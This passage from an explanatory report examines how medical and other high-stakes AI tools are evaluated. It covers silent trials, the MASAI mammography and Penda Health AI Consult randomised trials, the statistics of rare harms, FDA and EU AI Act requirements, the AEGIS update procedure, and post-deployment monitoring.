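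The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the kidneys were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format, which was JPEG in the training data and PNG in the silent trial. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84. The team then retrained the model on both the old and new data, and the AUROC was 0.92 in a second silent trial.

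*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that reviewing the differences beforehand could have saved time. That is probably true of the file format, but comparing only the patients would have pointed to the wrong cause.

A good overall result can also be based on very few patients in some groups. In the second silent trial, the model caught every blocked kidney in girls, and the researchers gave a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But the data included only six such cases, and some may have been repeat scans of the same child. Even if all six were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

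### What live data reveal

Old records can make a tool's inputs look more complete than they will be in use. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live patients than on old records. One possible reason is that some information in the hospital's data warehouse was not available to the models when they made their predictions. The paper recommends basing the final decision to deploy a model on its results in the silent trial.

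Delays can have a similar effect. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 2 pm and the laboratory sends the result at 4 pm. If the record shows only the time of the sample, a test on old records gives the tool the result two hours too early. In live use, the tool might raise an alert only after a doctor has noticed the problem.

A silent trial also shows when alerts would arrive. If 12 of a day's 24 alerts come just after the morning blood results, staff may be unable to answer them all in time, even though the average is only one an hour. *From compute to care*, which describes an early-warning system at a teaching hospital, reports that silent testing and a phased launch exposed unexpected faults in the models and data feeds. The team made many updates before the launch.

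The mix of patients can change too. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run on 375 chest X-ray examinations in May and June 2020. Patients deteriorated within 96 hours of 10.1% of these examinations, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. With the same alert threshold, a larger share of alerts would probably have been false.

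Silent trials work best where outcomes soon become known, as in weather forecasting. They work less well for a military staff, which may never learn whether a building that nobody struck was a headquarters.

### What researchers measure, and the CANAIRI project

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, February 2026) covers studies from 2015 to 2025. Of the 891 articles the reviewers found, 75 met their criteria for a silent trial. The great majority reported AUROC, positive predictive value or similar measures. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what on-site clinicians had established about the patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also paid less attention to how staff would interact with the tool and to the views of the people it would affect.

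The missing checks matter because recorded outcomes can be unreliable, like the billing codes in Epic's tests of its first sepsis model.

Researchers also used different names for silent trials, gave different reasons for running them and reported different details. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some trials used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist, so two hospitals could both report a successful silent trial even if one had only calculated an AUROC and the other had confirmed every diagnosis and counted every missing input.

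The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group, is writing guidance on silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the project in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. Besides accuracy, they want silent trials to cover data security, the choice of alert thresholds, the tool's fit with daily work and its fairness to local groups of patients. They also want hospitals to involve patients. Kwong's team did some of this by surveying families and timing the software, which took less than a minute to produce a prediction. McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

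### From accuracy to effects on decisions

A silent trial can't show whether a tool helps patients, because nobody acts on its output. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should treat an AI tool as an intervention, like a drug, and measure how it changes patients' outcomes. Suppose a sepsis tool correctly flags 100 patients in a silent trial, but doctors had already started treating 70 of them. If staff acted on half of the remaining 30 alerts, only 15 patients would get treatment sooner. False alarms might also take staff away from other patients.

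Existing care can also make a tool look worse than it is. If a tool predicts a cardiac arrest and a doctor who hasn't seen the prediction prevents the arrest, the silent trial counts a correct warning as a false alarm.

The next stage is a small live evaluation in which some users see the output. DECIDE-AI, an international guideline published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report about such studies. The IDEAL Collaboration, a group that promotes staged evaluation of new medical techniques, lists the guideline's four subjects: the tool's performance with users in a real clinic, its safety, how well it suits the people who use it, and preparations for a larger trial. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. For example, researchers should describe the intended users and the tool's place in patients'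 care. The guideline doesn't set a standard that a tool must reach.

Examining early use can reveal harms that accuracy scores miss. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses AI Consult, a tool in which a language model checks clinicians' notes and suggests changes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first version contained a risk that was fully removed in the final notes. These counts don't show whether the tool did more good than harm, because the risks may have differed in severity.

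### Two randomised trials

In a randomised trial, the tool is assigned at random, so the groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Any difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce is evidence of the tool's effect.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups' rates of interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography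 screening*).

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but the confidence interval allows for an increase of up to 18%.

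The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A clinic with different machines would still need its own silent trial.

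AI Consult was also tested in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review each officer's notes and show a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could apply that knowledge to the next patient.

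The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group.

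The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover with little treatment. Better decisions may therefore change few outcomes. Reviewers did rate diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. Penda and OpenAI staff had earlier studied an almost identical tool at Penda. Their paper, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), linked better notes to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

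A panel of doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. They then judged whether each officer's response was justified.

| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
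| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Most of the unjustified responses involved rejecting at least part of the advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. A hospital that prepared only for excessive trust would have missed the larger problem in this trial. But the harmful advice in the 2024 notes suggests the same clinics can have both problems.

### Rare cases in randomised trials

Neither trial provides much evidence about rare cases. The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral. Its planned subgroup analyses compared age groups, consultation times, and a few common conditions against all other conditions. It recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, none of which reviewers attributed to the tool. An independent safety board reviewed the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial, but only in response to harms that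 appeared. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Even a clearly positive trial can hide harm in a rare situation. Suppose a tool reduces the death rate among ordinary patients from 2% to 1.8%, but raises it from 10% to 30% in a situation that affects one patient in 1,000. With 10,000 patients in each group, the expected number of deaths is 183 with the tool and 201 without it. This total combines 20 fewer deaths among ordinary patients with two more in the rare situation. With only ten patients per group in that situation, three deaths instead of one would not stand out from chance, even if someone analysed those patients separately.

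MASAI was large, but its sensitivity and interval cancer figures imply only about 420 cancers in the AI group. A type that makes up 1% of breast cancers would have appeared there about four times. If the software gave that type a low risk score, only one radiologist would read the mammogram, and a few extra misses could go unnoticed among the 82 interval cancers.

Most trials are far smaller. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials, and 81% had a favourable main result. But 63% took place at a single centre, and the median trial analysed 359 patients. A situation that occurs in one in 1,000 patients has a 70% chance of never appearing in a trial of that size. Han and colleagues suspect publication bias, which would inflate the share of favourable results.

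Many tools never reach this stage. Only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, according to a study reported by HealthDay (2026).

### How long a trial would take

If a dangerous situation affects one patient in 1,000, a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year sees it about ten times a year. By the rule of three, the hospital needs 30 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate in that situation is below 10%, which takes about three years. If the tool makes one error, the hospital needs about 47 cases, or nearly five years.

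Silent trials are usually much shorter. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at a London children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. A situation that occurs in one of every 1,000 admissions would be expected to appear only about once in a run of that size.

A randomised comparison takes even longer. Suppose researchers want to know whether a tool doubles the rate of serious errors in the rare situation, from 10% to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 200 cases in each group.

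| | Cases a year | Time to collect 30 | Time to collect 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 10 | 3 years | 40 years |
| Twenty similar hospitals | 200 | 8 weeks | 2 years |

Pooling cases from many hospitals makes such trials possible, but the result is an average across those hospitals. With 30 cases from 20 hospitals, each contributes only one or two, so the trial shows little about how the tool works at a hospital with unusual equipment. The hospitals must also use the same definitions and the same version of the tool.

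Waiting to collect more cases is less useful when the model is updated often. If a developer replaces the model every year, one hospital collects only ten relevant cases for each version, and ten successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since newer models will probably perform better.

Researchers can also enrich the sample with rare cases. Recruiting at specialist centres makes these cases accumulate faster, although patients there may be more seriously ill than elsewhere. Researchers can instead enrol every patient in the rare situation but only a tenth of the others. This cuts follow-up work by about 90%, though the rare cases arrive no faster. To estimate the tool's average effect, the researchers then count each ordinary patient ten times. Both methods require identifying the dangerous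 situation in advance.

A hospital can show a useful tool's output in common situations and keep it hidden in a rare one until it has enough results, provided that the software can recognise the rare situation.

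## What regulators and buyers require before release

In the United States, a company can sell a medical decision-support tool without running a silent trial or a randomised trial. The evidence the company needs depends on whether the law treats the tool as a medical device and how closely it resembles devices already on the market.

### Which medical tools the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. A law firm's summary, Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, lists four criteria:

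- The software does not analyse medical images, diagnostic signals or patterns in repeated measurements.
- It displays or analyses patient data or general medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing it.
- The professional can review the reasoning behind a recommendation and so need not rely on the software alone.

Clinical decision support software must meet all four criteria to avoid FDA regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision keeps many earlier policies and does not fundamentally deregulate the software. However, the FDA will ease enforcement for some tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review.

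A tool that reads mammograms needs clearance, but one that matches a patient's diagnosis to a published guideline may not. A sepsis alarm probably counts as a medical device too, because it analyses repeated measurements. An article in the National Law Review says companies should expect oversight if their software gives time-critical directives or does not make its logic clear.

For tools outside the definition, the main safeguard is a clinician who can check the reasoning. The Ohio State experiment gives reason to doubt that safeguard, because participants followed misleading predictions even with the patients' data in front of them.

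### What clearance requires

A company usually brings a moderate-risk device to market through the 510(k) process, by showing that it is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The evidence may consist of bench tests, which don't involve patients. If the company tests both devices on the same kinds of patient, showing that they are equivalent doesn't establish how well either would work for other kinds. A device with no comparable device already on sale can go through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

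Clearance does not necessarily require evidence of better outcomes for patients, according to a medical summit report cited in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a study of roughly 1,000 AI devices, in which most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested and many recalls came within a year of clearance. To show that the missing tests led to the recalls, one would also need to know how many of the devices that stayed on the market were untested.

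Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI devices are locked after approval, so they don't learn from new patients. A predetermined change control plan lets a company update a device without a new application for each change. Under the FDA's current rules, set out in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers changes that still need a new application.

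The maker of a sepsis tool might plan to retrain it each year and release the new version only if it catches at least 75% of cases in a fixed test set. If hospitals buy new monitors, the maker can retrain the tool under the plan. Using the tool to diagnose a new disease would probably fall outside the plan. The plan speeds up the response to a foreseen shift, but it doesn't show how well the old version performs before the update arrives.

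### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical diagnostic classifier that falls into this category. EU medical-device law requires an independent body to assess the classifier because it informs decisions that could lead to a serious deterioration in health. That requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

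Several articles of the EU AI Act are relevant to distribution shift. Article 9 requires developers to test a system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 requires data that reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of the intended use. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 14, on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 72 requires developers to monitor the system after release, which includes collecting performance data and updating the technical documentation (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026).

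The Act sets no minimum figure for "appropriate" accuracy, and a developer can meet the duty on data without testing for events outside the intended use. These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, diagnostic software has to meet only the medical-device rules.

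### Defence

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against adversaries who adapt. But the directive does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways observed. Software that ranks targets for a commander therefore does not have to pass these tests, even if it uses the same image classifier as a missile that selects its own target.

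Some military AI policies cover decision aids as well as weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI, which called for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, also covers more than weapons. Such policies require testing but let each programme set its own pass mark. The results are usually secret, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

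### Declaring the intended operating conditions

No developer can test a system under every condition, so regulators in several fields let the developer declare where it is fit for use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency took this approach in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which applies to systems that assist pilots, among others. The developer lists the operating conditions, such as weather, geography and time of day, and shows that the training and test data cover them. For example, if a landing aid is declared for use only in daylight, the developer does not need night-time test cases.

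A claim that covers only declared conditions is easier to prove than a broader one, but its value depends on whether users notice when they leave those conditions. Suppose a landing aid errs on 1% of approaches in its declared conditions and 30% outside them, and 200 of every 10,000 approaches fall outside.

| | Errors inside | Errors outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews never switch the aid off | 98 | 60 | 158 |
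| Crews switch it off on 180 of the 200 approaches | 98 | 6 | 104 |

Declared conditions protect users only from differences that someone can name and observe. Pilots can see that it is dark or foggy, and a hospital can check a patient's age or the make of a scanner, but it can't check that no new disease has appeared. The first COVID-19 patients would have met the declared conditions of a tool for adults with signs of pneumonia.

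### AEGIS

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turned the American and European rules on updates into a procedure that a computer can run. A preprint appeared in March 2026, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the study that October. Whenever new patient data arrive, the developer retrains the model and tests it on a fixed set of patients that never enters the training data. The procedure then gives one of four decisions on the new model. A separate alarm concerns the model already in use, which the developer tests on the newest patients. These were the main conditions in a trial run with a sepsis model:

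| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model |
| Conditional approval | 30–70% of monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm | The model in use falls below 0.65 or clearly below its earlier sensitivity, or over 90% of inputs have shifted |

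The procedure can raise the alarm alongside any decision. If it rejects the new model and raises the alarm about the old one, the hospital has no safe version to use.

The sepsis run had 11 rounds. The first six used patients from one hospital, and all ended in approval. In later rounds the researchers mixed in patients from a second hospital or corrupted the data to trigger each of the other outputs. In the last round they reversed 80% of the sepsis labels in a large new batch. The retrained model's sensitivity fell to 0.428, so the procedure rejected it. Its AUROC was still 0.912, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the failure.

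The run shows that the rules work together, but the preprint appears to contain a mistake. In the ninth round, the new model's sensitivity was 0.697, which is 0.026 below the reference. Under the stated rule it should have gone to clinical review, but the preprint reports an approval. The thresholds also leave a gap, because a shift in 80% of inputs is too large for conditional approval and too small to set off the alarm.

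A second run used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. Its score measured the overlap between its outline and an expert's, where 1 is perfect. The fixed test set contained only patients scanned after treatment. When the researchers began adding scans from before surgery, the score on new batches rose from 0.89 to 0.93 over several rounds, but the score on the fixed set fell from 0.74 to 0.71, so the procedure rejected those later models. Rejecting them is right for a hospital that still scans mostly treated patients, but a hospital whose patients had changed might have been better off with one of them. Rejecting models that do worse on a fixed test set preserves performance under the old conditions, so someone has to decide when those conditions no longer matter.

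### Monitoring after release

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose to replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have a known rate of false alarms. One test asks whether the patients have changed. If they have, a second asks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ:

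performance before release − performance now > τ

If it has, the hospital looks for the groups of patients affected and collects more confirmed diagnoses from them to recalibrate the model.

The shortage of confirmed diagnoses makes it slow to detect a rise in a tool's error rate. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the hospital treats any rise as a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% false alarm rate, the hospital needs about 250 patients with confirmed diagnoses. If it confirms ten a week while the tool advises on 100 patients a week, detection takes about 25 weeks, and the tool makes about 125 extra errors in the meantime. Testing for a change in the patients needs no diagnoses and can be much faster, but many such changes are harmless.

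Monitoring complements testing before release because it covers later changes, such as a hospital's new treatments and equipment. It suits harms that are small, frequent and reversible, because the hospital can learn enough from early errors to prevent many later ones. It can't replace earlier testing where the first failure could do severe harm. A system that advises a president on a missile warning might only ever face one real case. Statistical tests compare groups of cases, and the first decision could start a war before there was a second case to compare.

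### When compliance data pass for evaluation

Regulators collect reports of harm, but these reports are poor evidence of a system's safety. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study of an FDA database that held 943 reports on 823 AI devices for 2010–2023. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so it never enters the database.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a paper from September, examine the same problem in self-driving cars. California made companies report how often their test cars' automated driving disengaged. The state didn't design these reports for comparing companies, which chose different roads and conditions. Lin and colleagues identify four ways such data can mislead:

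- The recorded event may not measure safety.
- The number of opportunities for failure may be unknown.
- The conditions may differ from those in the claim.
- The company may control what enters the record.

The second problem is that incident counts can mislead without information on how widely each tool is used. In an invented example, tool A has 12 reported incidents in 100 hospitals and tool B has three in ten, so A has four times as many incidents but fewer than half as many per hospital. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to write down the outcome, the exposure, the conditions and the comparison before interpreting such data. This "evaluation contract" would expose weak claims, but evaluators would still need figures that often only the operator has.

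### What buyers can demand

A buyer can ask for more testing than a regulator does, unless the contract forbids it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school whose licence for an AI platform would have prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed at the last minute.

US federal agencies have stronger rules. Under White House budget office guidance from 2025, an agency must test "high-impact" AI before use in conditions that reflect the real world, have an independent reviewer check its impact assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. Its contracts must allow for this. Ho and colleagues point out that a later administration can rescind such guidance, and argue that agencies should rest evaluation on existing statutes about performance, evidence and procurement. They propose three levels:

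- Every AI project reports yearly on measures tied to its purpose.
- Where the stakes are higher, contracts make suppliers monitor quality continuously and provide evidence of it.
- High-stakes projects get a pilot or a randomised trial, because benchmarks and audits can't show whether a system caused an improvement.

The legal authority is real, but examples from two US departments suggest that it is not enough. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, and none appeared in its 2025 evaluation plan. The department also reported that a system for flagging suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten every target, but no target concerned accuracy or false alarms. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. Without money and independent staff, agencies can easily end up meeting a legal duty to evaluate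 only on paper.

### How much evidence to require

Producing more evidence takes money and time. Tobey and colleagues complain of overlapping rules that are redundant yet different enough to cause waste. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the AI Act's extra duties as manageable for a company that already complies with medical-device law, though a small newcomer might find them harder to meet. Ho and colleagues answer the charge that evaluation slows innovation by arguing that it makes suppliers compete on results instead of marketing. In a randomised trial they describe, staff who handled unemployment claims in Colorado liked an AI assistant, but it did not save them time. An agency that relied on staff satisfaction could have paid for the assistant expecting faster work and not got it.

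Delaying release can also lead to deaths. In the earlier example, a tool cuts ordinary patients' death rate from 2% to 1.8% but raises it from 10% to 30% in a situation affecting one patient in 1,000. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would have about 18 fewer deaths a year with the tool, even counting the two extra deaths in the rare situation. If it waited three years to collect 30 of the rare cases and find the fault, about 54 more patients would die than if it had used the tool from the start. The tool does more harm than good only if the rare situation affects more than about 1% of patients, as it might in an epidemic.

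This is a strong argument against requiring proof of safety in every rare situation, but it holds only if someone has already measured the benefit. In the Kenyan trial, treatment plans improved but patients' outcomes did not clearly improve, so good advice alone doesn't establish that delaying release leads to more deaths. Regulators and buyers can reasonably require a trial of the benefit in ordinary use first, then accept more uncertainty about rare harms once that benefit is clear.

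The argument that withholding a system can also do harm is weaker for nuclear warning. Sarah Mineiro argued that faster analysis might give a president more time, but nobody has measured that benefit in a real crisis, and the harm from one error could outweigh it.

Regulators can reduce the harm done by delaying a tool if they allow its early release for a narrower use. In the hospital example, if staff could recognise the rare situation and ignore the tool there, they would prevent about 20 deaths a year without causing the extra two.
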